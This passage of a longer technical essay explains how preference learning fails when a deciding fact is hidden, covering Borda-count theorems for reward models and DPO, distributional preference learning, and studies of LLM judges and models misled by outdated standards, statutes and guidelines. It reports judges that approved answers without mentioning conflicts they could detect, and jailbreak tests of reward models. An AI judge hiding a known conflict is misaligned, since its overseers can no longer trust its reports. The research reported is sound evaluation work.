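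For the last of these, the robot first has to detect that something is missing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people pushed a robot arm to correct its distance from a table or a person, or the angle of a cup. Sometimes the researchers removed the relevant feature from the robot's list. The robot estimated how well its remaining features explained each push, and the estimate was usually close to zero when the relevant one was missing. A robot that learned from every push, whatever the estimate, changed its weights on features the person had not meant to correct, much as the feeding model put weight on a joint angle.

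This check can fail when a listed feature happens to correlate with the missing one. In the cube test, colour alone could explain every training choice, so a robot with no measure of size would have had no sign that a feature was missing.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot that does notice asks the person to teach it the feature directly. To teach it about being above a laptop, the person guides the arm from over the laptop to somewhere well away from it, and repeats this a few times from different places. A neural network learns a quantity that falls steadily along each path. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot then adds the new feature to its list and uses the correction it could not explain before to work out how much the feature matters.

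A guided path changes many things at once, including the arm's height and the angles of its joints. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), an October paper that builds on this work, lets the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same. Only the object changes, so the new feature can't be a joint angle. That would have ruled out one of the feeding model's mistakes.

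All these methods still need the robot's sensors to pick up some trace of the fact. The network that Bobu and colleagues use builds a new feature from the robot's raw input. If that input has no trace of the food, demonstrations with full and empty spoons can't teach the network the difference. Someone would have to add a camera or a scale. The added sensor might be needed only while the reward model is learning and the robot is training, because the robot trained on the true reward fed the patient 99% of the time without seeing the food.

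## Ratings collected without the fact that decided them

A developer can add a camera or a scale to record more facts in new comparisons, but not in those already collected. The people who made the earlier comparisons may have known a deciding fact that nobody wrote down. Training will still give every item a score, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out in 2023 what that score measures.

They use the same function as the milk example, u(a, z), where a is the part of the item that the learner sees and z is the hidden context. Each comparison comes with its own z. The person sees z and picks whichever item is worth more, or tosses a coin if they are worth the same. The learner sees only the choice. However many choices it collects, it can learn only how often each item beats each of the others:

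p(a, b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z)) + ½ × P(u(a, z) = u(b, z))

The mathematics is the same whether z is a fact about the item, the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

### Training as an election

Their main theorem is that standard training with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks items by Borda count, which is a voting rule. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual version. Each voter ranks m candidates and gives m − 1 points to the top one, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0. A candidate therefore gets one point from a voter for every rival it beats. In preference learning, the Borda count of an item is its average win rate:

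BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all items b

An item compared with itself counts as half a win.

The proof starts from the formula, which predicts a win rate for every pair from the gap between their scores. Once training has found the best scores, each item's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, must equal its actual wins, because otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. If a had more actual wins than b but no higher a score, the formula would predict that a does no better than b against any opponent, so a's predicted total could not be higher than b's. That contradicts a's higher actual total, so a must have the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give any item any score.

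With two options, ranking by Borda count is the same as taking a majority vote. A household that reads every date prefers serving the milk in 80% of comparisons, so serving it has a Borda count of (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 and throwing it away has 0.35. A robot that can't see the date ranks serving first, although serving has an expected utility of −12 and throwing the milk away has −3.

With more options, the ranking of these two can depend on what the others are. Suppose the comparisons also include four bad options, such as pouring the milk into the toaster, each worth between −4 and −20 whatever the date. Throwing the milk away always beats them. Serving it beats them when the milk is fresh but loses to them when it is spoiled, because food poisoning is worse than a ruined toaster.

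| | Wins against the other main option | Wins against each bad idea | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the milk | 80% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Throw it away | 20% | 100% | 0.78 |

Now the robot throws the milk away, which is correct, but only by luck. If spoiled milk were worth −21 instead of −100, every comparison would have the same result and the robot would still throw the milk away, even though serving it would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−21) = 3.8 on average.

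Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training minimises the mismatch between predicted and actual win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When no set of scores can match all the win rates, the choice of pairs affects which win rates the model gets wrong. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not remove those errors.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, checked how often this might matter with real opinions. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much different groups of people liked each answer option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, about a fifth, and the top option for 136. For half of those 306, shifting less than 23% of the appearances between options was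 enough to change the ranking.

They also extended the theorem to direct preference optimization, or DPO, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the answers people preferred relative to the ones they rejected. The model's implied score for an answer is

β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

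where β is a constant that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. Shirali and colleagues prove that these scores also rank answers by Borda count, with each alternative weighted by how often it appears. In one of their examples, half the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. But raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% makes DPO prefer the first answer to the second, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

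### When the vote matches the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the Borda count ranks items by expected utility. The hidden context must shift each item's worth by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution, and small differences between these shifts must be possible. An item with a higher average worth is then more likely to beat any given opponent, so it has a higher Borda count. This condition is a reasonable description of raters who make small errors of judgment that are about equally large for every item. It doesn't describe the milk, where the date changes the worth of serving it by 110 points but doesn't change the worth of throwing it away.

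In one example, most people prefer the better item in every pair, yet training still ranks the items wrongly.

| Item | Worth | Average worth | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 in 60% of cases, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 in 90% of cases, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | Always 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Item a beats each of the others 60% of the time, but b beats c 90% of the time, and those wins over c rank b first. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this type of loss by dividing the best possible average utility by the average utility that training achieves. Here the ratio is 6/2.8, or about 2.1.

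A developer could avoid this error by applying a different voting rule to the same win rates, such as counting how many opponents an item beats by a majority, but that would not help with the milk. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that no method can always rank items by expected utility from comparisons alone needs only two items. One is always worth 0. In the first case, the other is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, so its average is 1. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth 1 or −3, so its average is −1. It wins half of its comparisons in both cases, so any method must give the same ranking in both and be wrong in one of them. Similarly, serving the milk wins 80% of comparisons whether spoiled milk is worth −100 or −20, but serving is the right choice only if it is worth −20.

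This proof assumes that people always choose the better item. Real people make mistakes, more often when two items are close in worth, so their mistakes can give information about the size of the gap. But Shirali and colleagues prove that, even if everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula, no method can always learn the ranking by average worth when the comparisons are anonymous and there are at least two types of people.

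Some methods make progress by assuming more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, change the training penalty so that it depends on whether a score predicts each choice correctly, but not on how confidently. Under what they call mild assumptions, this recovers the ranking by average utility. In simulations with AI personas in place of people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. The milk example must violate those assumptions, because ranking serving first gets 80% of the choices right and ranking it second gets only 20%.

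Asking for scores instead of comparisons would solve the problem in principle. If the household scored each carton on the scale in the milk table, ordinary regression would estimate the average, −12. But people find it hard to score things consistently.

### The students who needed the grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, and some answers mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This makes the answers slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

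Suppose that reading about the grant inconveniences each high-income student by 1 point and benefits each low-income student by 50 points. If 80% of the students are high-income, mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 50 = 9.2 points, but it loses 80% of the comparisons.

Income plays the same role here as the date on the milk, but the average is less obviously the right standard. The same household drinks from every carton, so it has good reason to care about its average result. Averaging over students sets one student's gain against another's inconvenience, which not everybody accepts. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that it could be quite dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

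The link with voting also means raters can gain by lying. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can lower its closest rival's Borda count by claiming to prefer even a terrible answer to that rival. This incentive to lie is another hidden influence on the data.

### A range of scores for each item

Since the average can't always be recovered, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest at least detecting where hidden context matters. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each item a whole distribution of possible scores. In one version, the model produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each item. The probability that a beats b is then

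P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. A choice that the model thought 80% likely costs 0.22, and one that it thought 20% likely costs 1.61. The other version gives each item a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores, and the loss works the same way.

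The spread is visible in an item's wins and losses. An item whose value depends on a hidden fact sometimes beats the best items and sometimes loses to the worst, as serving the milk did against the toaster, while an item with one steady value beats nearly everything worse and loses to nearly everything better. More comparisons do not shrink the spread to zero, because it comes from the missing fact.

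In a simple test, the items were numbers from 0 to 1. Each number below 0.8 was worth itself, while each number from 0.8 up was worth either double or nothing, with equal chances. Every item's average worth was therefore the number itself, so 1 was the best choice. Standard training gave the highest scores to items just below 0.8. The new method correctly found a wide spread in the possible worth of each item from 0.8 up.

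For a whole dataset, they calculate how much of the variation in scores the visible features explain:

r² = variance of μ across items / (variance of μ across items + average variance within items)

If the means have a variance of 3 and the average variance within items is 1, then r² is 0.75, and hidden context accounts for the remaining quarter of the variance.

They tested this in 2023 on an Anthropic dataset in which people compared chatbot answers. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The combined data did not record which criterion applied. These were the r² values for reward models based on the language model Llama 2.

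| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions had a lower r² when the criterion was missing. But the researchers had made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data. Most of the original harmlessness comparisons involved requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the models could infer the criterion from the question. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

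The values are also hard to interpret without a comparison. One version gave an r² of 0.53 for the combined data, and the other gave the same value for harmlessness alone. A developer with one dataset and a result of 0.53 would not know whether an important fact was missing.

The researchers then used the spread to make more cautious versions of the reward models, which scored each answer by its 1% quantile, the value that its score falls below only 1% of the time. They collected pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one.

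| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
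| Ten scores, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last four rows all use the combined data. Learning a distribution did not help by itself, and scoring by the mean was somewhat worse than the standard method. The improvement came from scoring cautiously, by the 1% quantile instead of the mean. For example, one prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean score than a refusal but also a much wider spread, so its 1% quantile was lower. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

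A cautious robot would also throw the milk away, because serving is worse than throwing away in 20% of cases and the 1% quantile reflects those cases. It would still throw the milk away if spoiled milk were worth −20, or if only one carton in fifty were spoiled, even though serving would be better on average in either case.

The method also doesn't identify the missing fact. A wide spread could come from a date, a rater's income, a second set of instructions or carelessness. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this work, Hadfield-Menell describes detection as the method's main use and says that high variance is a reason for "going in and looking at your data more carefully". That is sensible advice, but the data may not include the missing fact.

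### Knowing who made each comparison

Raters may split evenly between two answers because half firmly prefer one and half the other, because they all find the choice a toss-up and answer at random, or because they all wanted to say "neither" but the form made them choose. A developer should respond differently in each case, perhaps by personalising the answers in the first, averaging out the noise in the second and asking a better question in the third. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way choices don't contain enough information to distinguish these cases.

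Asking the same people again separates firm disagreement from random answers. Record each choice as +1 or −1, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be one person's answers to the same question on two occasions. The amount of persistent disagreement, τ, is

τ = average of (Y₁ × Y₂) − (average of Y)²

Equivalently, τ/2 is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. If different people disagree 50% of the time and individuals change their own answers 10% of the time, then τ is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. Letting people abstain shows how many had no preference, and the two changes together determine all three quantities. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data. Real people might remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random choices look like firm opinions.

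Knowing who rated the milk would not help, because the hidden fact is about the carton. Someone who serves the milk on Monday and throws it away on Tuesday looks fickle unless the records show that these were different cartons. If they do, the same calculation works with cartons in place of people. Choices about two different cartons disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, while repeated choices about the same carton on the same day never disagree. The robot would then know that something about the carton determines the choice, but not what it is or how bad spoiled milk is.

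Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same person to improve DPO. Let m be the average gap in worth between two answers and v the variance of that gap across people. If σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the Bradley–Terry formula and σ″ is its second derivative, then the share of people who choose the first answer is roughly

σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × v

Standard DPO in effect leaves out the second term. Pairs of comparisons by the same person can supply v, but anonymous comparisons can't. In a small simulation with three types of user, standard DPO favoured the middle type's favourite answers, although the other two types' favourites were worth more on average. The correction moved it towards the other two types' favourites.

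The correction is an approximation that works best when people don't differ too much. In the milk example, where the carton again takes the place of the person, m is −9 and v is 1,936, so the formula predicts that serving wins about 12% of comparisons, when it actually wins 80%.

With much richer data, a learner can recover the average exactly. Suppose every type of person judges every pair, and the learner keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. If one type prefers answer A by 3 points and another prefers answer B by 1 point, then under the Bradley–Terry formula the odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are e³ × e⁻¹ = e², or about 7.4 to 1. Multiplying the odds adds the preference gaps, so the learner can calculate their total, and therefore their average, from the unanimous choices.

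Shirali and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Agreement with the average preference rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, the method discards every comparison on which people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, no training loss of this general form can use those comparisons and still guarantee the right answer. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

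The unanimous choices are informative only because people sometimes choose the option they like less. With a gap of 13 points, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that a household would throw away a fresh carton about two times in a million. Households would therefore almost never make the same choice about a fresh carton and a spoiled one, and the learner would have practically nothing to learn from.

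### Choosing among three

Another proposal is to show people more options at a time. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that comparisons of two items are not enough to reveal the different tastes in a population when each person makes only a limited number of them. When people choose among three items, one choice per person can be enough, given enough people.

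To see why, suppose half of a population likes long summaries and the other half likes short ones, each by 3 points per step from short to medium to long. Offered any two summaries, the population splits 50–50, exactly as it would if nobody cared about length. Offered all three, people who don't care would choose the medium one a third of the time. In the divided population, hardly anyone does:

1 / (e³ + 1 + e⁻³) ≈ 5%

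The general result comes from a 2012 econometrics theorem. It requires that each person's score is a weighted sum of known features, that the items vary enough in those features, that people's tastes are unrelated to which items they see, and that the distribution of tastes doesn't have too many extreme values. Many varied two-way comparisons by the same person would also work, but Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model.

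Their training method alternates between two steps. It estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group from how well that group's model predicts the person's choices. Then it retrains each model, giving more weight to the people likely to belong to its group. They tested the method on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice from each user. For the opposites, three-way choices raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plenty of data with the true personalities recorded reached 71–77%, so recording the hidden context was still far better than inferring it.

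Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, keep the two options but also record how long people take to choose, which can indicate how strong a preference is. They prove that without response times, a model can fail to adapt to a new person even after unlimited examples. Their proof covers only a simple one-layer network, although they describe the result as a fundamental limit of two-way choices, and Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied choices by one person do reveal that person's tastes. Response time may not help much with milk, though, since people would probably reject spoiled milk equally quickly whether it was worth −20 or −100.

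Several of these methods produce a set of models instead of one. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) also does this, without needing to know who belongs to which group. If a single model has to serve everyone, Chidambaram and colleagues choose the one that minimises the largest regret, which is the most any group loses compared with having its own model. With the true milk payoffs, the largest regret is 97 points for serving and 13 for throwing away, so the chosen model throws the milk away. It would do so even if only one carton in a thousand were spoiled, when serving would be worth 9.89 points on average.

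Keeping the models separate works better when preferences differ between people than when they depend on the milk's date. A chatbot can ask a new user a few questions to work out which model suits them. From the breakfast records, a robot could at best learn one model that always serves the milk and another that always throws it away, and it would still need the date to know which one to use for a given carton.

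## Documents that have been replaced: when worth depends on the date

A robot can read the date it needs off a milk carton, but a document usually doesn't show the date that matters, which is when it was replaced. A technical standard, a statute or a medical guideline is dated when it is issued, before anyone knows when it will be replaced.

In July 2011 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published RFC 6312, a guide to using the newer system of internet addresses in mobile networks. In August it replaced RFC 6312 with RFC 6342, which had the same title and abstract.

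In the notation of the milk example, a is the text and z is the period in which it applies. A document applies on date t if

start ≤ t < end

The date a document takes effect is usually on its first page, but the date it stops applying depends on another document. The date t comes from the question and can be in the past, so an old document is sometimes the right one to use.

### Four judges and 48 replaced standards

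A company that uses a language model to answer questions about regulations can have an AI judge check the answers. It can also give the judge a record of which documents have replaced which, but such records usually have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests how judges deal with these gaps.

The test used 48 cases from the publisher's own index in which one RFC had replaced another. Each question asked which document specified something as of a given date. The judge had to check four answers for each replacement, each citing one document.

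| The answer cites | Date in the question | Correct? | What the item checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replaced document (the fault) | After the replacement | No | Whether the judge notices the replacement |
| Its successor | After the replacement | Yes | Whether the judge accepts the current document |
| The replaced document | Before the replacement | Yes | Whether the judge compares dates or just objects to old documents |
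| An older document, from another pair, that a newer one updated but did not replace (the decoy) | After the update | Yes | Whether the judge objects whenever a newer document exists |

The correct answers are needed because a judge can catch most faults without checking whether the cited document still applied. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that cited the same documents at a date when they still applied, so it was mostly objecting to the documents' age. The four judges in the main test almost never flagged such answers.

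The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement or named the other document, so the judges had to infer that one document had replaced the other. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason.

When the judges also received a line from a complete record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. The record also reduced false alarms on the decoys (e.g. from 6 to 0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). But a short program that looks up each document in the record would get everything right without a language model.

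The researchers then deleted half the links at random. The record now listed 24 of the replaced documents as "in force". These are the numbers of faults each judge caught among those 24, with both texts in view every time.

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled unverified | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
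| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did much worse with the "in force" line than with no record, and no judge given the line caught a fault that it had missed without the line. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge approved the answer without objection.

Leaving out the replacement was enough, without any false statement, to make the judges miss replacements that they could find from the texts. The line "in force" was false for these documents, but with the true line "no replacement recorded", the judges still missed most or all of the same replacements.

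Shah and colleagues repeated the comparison between the texts alone and the "in force" line with a second random set of deleted links. Again, every judge lost catches and gained none. The two sets overlapped. Across the 36 different replacements they covered, the share of faults caught fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 each for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. These figures are too uncertain to rank the judges. In the pilot, which deleted different links, Claude had kept 10 of its 11 catches.

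### How much a silent record is worth

The judges were not being foolish. If nothing has replaced a document, an accurate record will have no replacement listed for it, so an empty entry is some evidence that the document is current. How strong this evidence is depends on how many replacements the record omits. Let m be the share of real replacements that are missing. A replaced document then has an empty entry with probability m, and a current one always does, so

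odds of replacement after seeing an empty entry = odds before × m

Suppose the two abstracts make a judge 90% sure that the newer document replaced the older one, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the record omits 1% of replacements, an empty entry lowers the odds to 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8%, and the judge should approve the citation. If the record omits half of them, as in this test, an empty entry lowers the odds only to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, and the judge should flag the citation.

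Nobody had told the judges how much was missing from the record. Shah and colleagues accept that relying on it was therefore defensible, and that the fault may lie with a record that doesn't disclose its gaps. But the judges gave no sign that the texts and the record disagreed, which a careful human checker would probably have mentioned.

The judges may have approved without comment partly because the reply form had no place to report a conflict. In a later exploratory run, the researchers let them report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini, at least, had often approved without comment when it could identify a conflict.

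Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the catches they had lost when the record was labelled as an unverified note or came with a warning that it omitted some replacements. Claude had lost only eight, too few for its recovery to be statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 it had lost. Changing the heading altered the verdicts even though the documents stayed the same, as with labels naming an author.

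The false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 had flagged none of the 48 decoys with the plain "in force" line, but it flagged 8 with the warning, the same number as from the texts alone. Gemini's count rose from 0 to 6 and Claude's from 4 to 7.

Shah and colleagues think this looks more like a return to the texts than like better use of the record. They argue that because the record was right about the decoys, a judge that weighed both sources would have no reason to flag more of them. Under the formula, however, such a judge does have a reason to flag more decoys.

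The "in force" line is the same for a decoy and a fault with a deleted link, so a judge can't use the record to tell them apart. A judge that learns the record has gaps should become more suspicious of both. A better test would be to give judges different values of m and see whether their verdicts change gradually.

Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm missed replacements and false alarms do. With GPT-5.5, the warning raised the number of replacements caught from 9 to 23 of 24 (58 percentage points) and the number of false alarms on decoys from 0 to 8 of 48 (17 points). If a collection has ten correct citations like the decoys for every unrecorded replacement, the warning adds about three false alarms for each extra replacement it catches. It is then worth having if a missed replacement does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm, which is more plausible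 for a drug dose than for a footnote.

The results may not carry over to other collections, such as contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the original. A new RFC usually repeats much of its predecessor's title and abstract, and the judges seem to have relied on this resemblance to identify replacements. All the decoys they flagged from the texts alone had nearly the same title as the newer document. Of the 15 replacements whose titles differed, GPT-5.5 still caught 13, but Claude caught 7 and Gemma only 2.

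The test also used abstracts instead of full documents and covered only complete replacements. The researchers deleted links at random, but a real record is more likely to lack last month's amendment than one from ten years ago. The absence of a recorded amendment is therefore weaker evidence against a recent change than against an old one.

### The same recommendation on two dates

An old document can also mislead a model that writes answers. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 recommendations in medicine, law, software and platform policy that official sources had later reversed. They asked models about each recommendation, first without a document and then with a genuine but outdated one, and counted how often the document made a model abandon a right answer.

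On the medical questions, a document headed only with its year overturned 30% of the right answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew raised these figures to 66% and 75%, though that partly measures how readily they follow instructions. In medicine, an outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 right answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model, but it overturned only 16 of 79 in the other three areas.

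These tests don't show whether a model can tell when a document applies. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues therefore kept the old document, the question and the two possible answers the same, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. On one date the recommendation still applied, and on the other it no longer did. They measured

gap = share choosing the old answer while it applied − share choosing it afterwards

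The gap would be 1 for a model that always switched correctly and 0 for a model whose choices did not depend on the date.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models switched answers for only 6 and 7 of the 50 reversals. When it stated when the old evidence stopped applying, they switched nearly every time.

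A guideline from 2015 may still apply in 2025, and nothing in the dates-only prompt showed otherwise. A model could know that a guideline had been reversed only if it had learned this in training, and the researchers did not limit the test to reversals that each model knew about. The low figures therefore don't establish that the models ignored the dates, because they combine cases where a model didn't know about the reversal with cases where it knew but didn't act on it.

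The small models show the second problem more clearly. They had the end date in the prompt and still mostly failed to switch, like the robot that has the milk's date but doesn't use it when scoring the carton. For the large models, stating the end date reduced the task to comparing two dates, which they can do. All four models date from 2024, and choosing between two answers is easier than writing advice.

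Newer models still have trouble when they must write the advice themselves. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of them, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but fully incorporated the revision in only 77.9%.

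A model can fall short in this way without repeating the old advice. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model whose errors the researchers analysed, fully incorporated 58.5% of the revisions but kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often it left something out, such as a condition on which patients the new advice covers. Telling it to prioritise the revised evidence reduced the outdated content to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers. Another language model did most of the grading, although two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers also found a large gap between recognising a revision and applying all of it.

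### When the older version is the right one

A simple remedy is to prefer the newest document. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents partly by date before the model saw them. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, but when the dates were wrong, the method never chose the up-to-date document.

Even when the date of every version is known, the newest can be the wrong one to use. Suppose that in March 2017 a German police officer ordered a blood test for a driver who seemed drunk, without asking a judge, although one was available. That was unlawful at the time. In August 2017 a new version of the law came into force that lets the police order such tests themselves, so someone who applied today's law to the March case would wrongly conclude that the order was lawful.

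In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on 312 questions about German statutes. For 113 of them, the answer depended on an older version of a single provision. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right legal conclusion on 35% of these from memory and on 64% with web search. When a program extracted the date from the question and supplied only provisions in force on that date, the figure rose to 81%. Web search did noticeably worse on cases from before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages.

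Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can be right by luck. On a separate set about recent amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 answering from memory reached the right conclusion 40% of the time but never gave fully correct reasoning. A language model wrote the questions, though legal experts rejected more than half of them. Every question stated its date clearly, whereas real clients may not mention when something happened.

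Search works better for current rules. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds. In one experiment, web search raised the scores of all ten models to between 84% and 95%, even on questions designed so that the easiest answer to find online was out of date or foreign. The gain was smaller in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a Google study by Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026). Search raised adherence to newly updated guidance by 4.6 points, but adherence remained far below what models achieved when given the guidance itself.

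Filtering by date works only if someone has recorded when each version applied. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, describe temporal databases, which store a start and end date with every fact. The researchers used these databases to check both models' answers and the dates in their explanations, and found that on average 21.7% of responses gave the right answer but wrong dates.

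In such a database, a president who is still in office has a blank end date. If the president leaves and nobody updates the entry, it still looks current, as a replaced RFC does when its record lacks the link to its replacement. A blank can mean that nothing has changed or that nobody has checked. Storing the date of the last check with it would help distinguish the two, because a blank confirmed yesterday is much better evidence than one confirmed three years ago.

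### Answer keys go out of date too

Researchers usually grade a model by comparing its answers with stored ones, which can be out of date. One widely used test, released in 2023, still lists China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, compared the stored answers in five popular tests with current information. For questions whose answers change over time, 24% to 64% of the stored answers were out of date by July 2025. Depending on the test and the model, 8% to 24% of the models' answers to these questions were up to date but marked wrong.

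A model with newer knowledge can therefore score lower than one that stopped learning when the test came out. The exact figures are uncertain because an automated search supplied the current answers, and human reviewers accepted only about 90% of those they checked. Some answer keys go out of date much faster. In *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial search, the answers to 56 of 85 questions changed between 14 and 16 September 2026.

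Epstein found an outdated answer key in a test written to measure knowledge of current rules. One question asked for the minimum length of preventive treatment for an Aboriginal teenager after acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The key, from a 2017 review, was ten years or until age 21. In 2020 the Australian guideline changed this to five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Of the 28 models, 19 gave the current answer and were marked wrong, while 8 gave the 2017 answer and were marked correct.

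An automatic check in the test fetched each source again and confirmed that it still contained the quoted sentence. A check like that can't detect that a source has been replaced, because the sentence in the 2017 review stays the same whatever later guidelines contain.

The models themselves gave outdated answers. On a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong, and 25 gave the earlier rule. All 28 answered correctly when given the current text. Epstein could classify only 153 of the 571 wrong answers from ten models, and 66% of those 153 were old Australian rules.

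When a model gets a changing rule wrong, its answer may not be an earlier version of the rule. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked for figures in Norwegian law on stated dates and compared each answer with the history of that figure. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure from an earlier version in 6.5% of its answers and some other wrong figure in 46.4%. A few of the other wrong figures may be older than the recorded history, but many were probably never the law. Telling a model when a rule changed won't help if it never learned the rule.

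Preference comparisons can go out of date, just as answer keys can. Suppose raters compared the ten-year and five-year answers about rheumatic fever 700 times before the guideline changed and 300 times after, and always chose the answer that was correct at the time. The ten-year answer wins 70% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on all of them today will prefer it.

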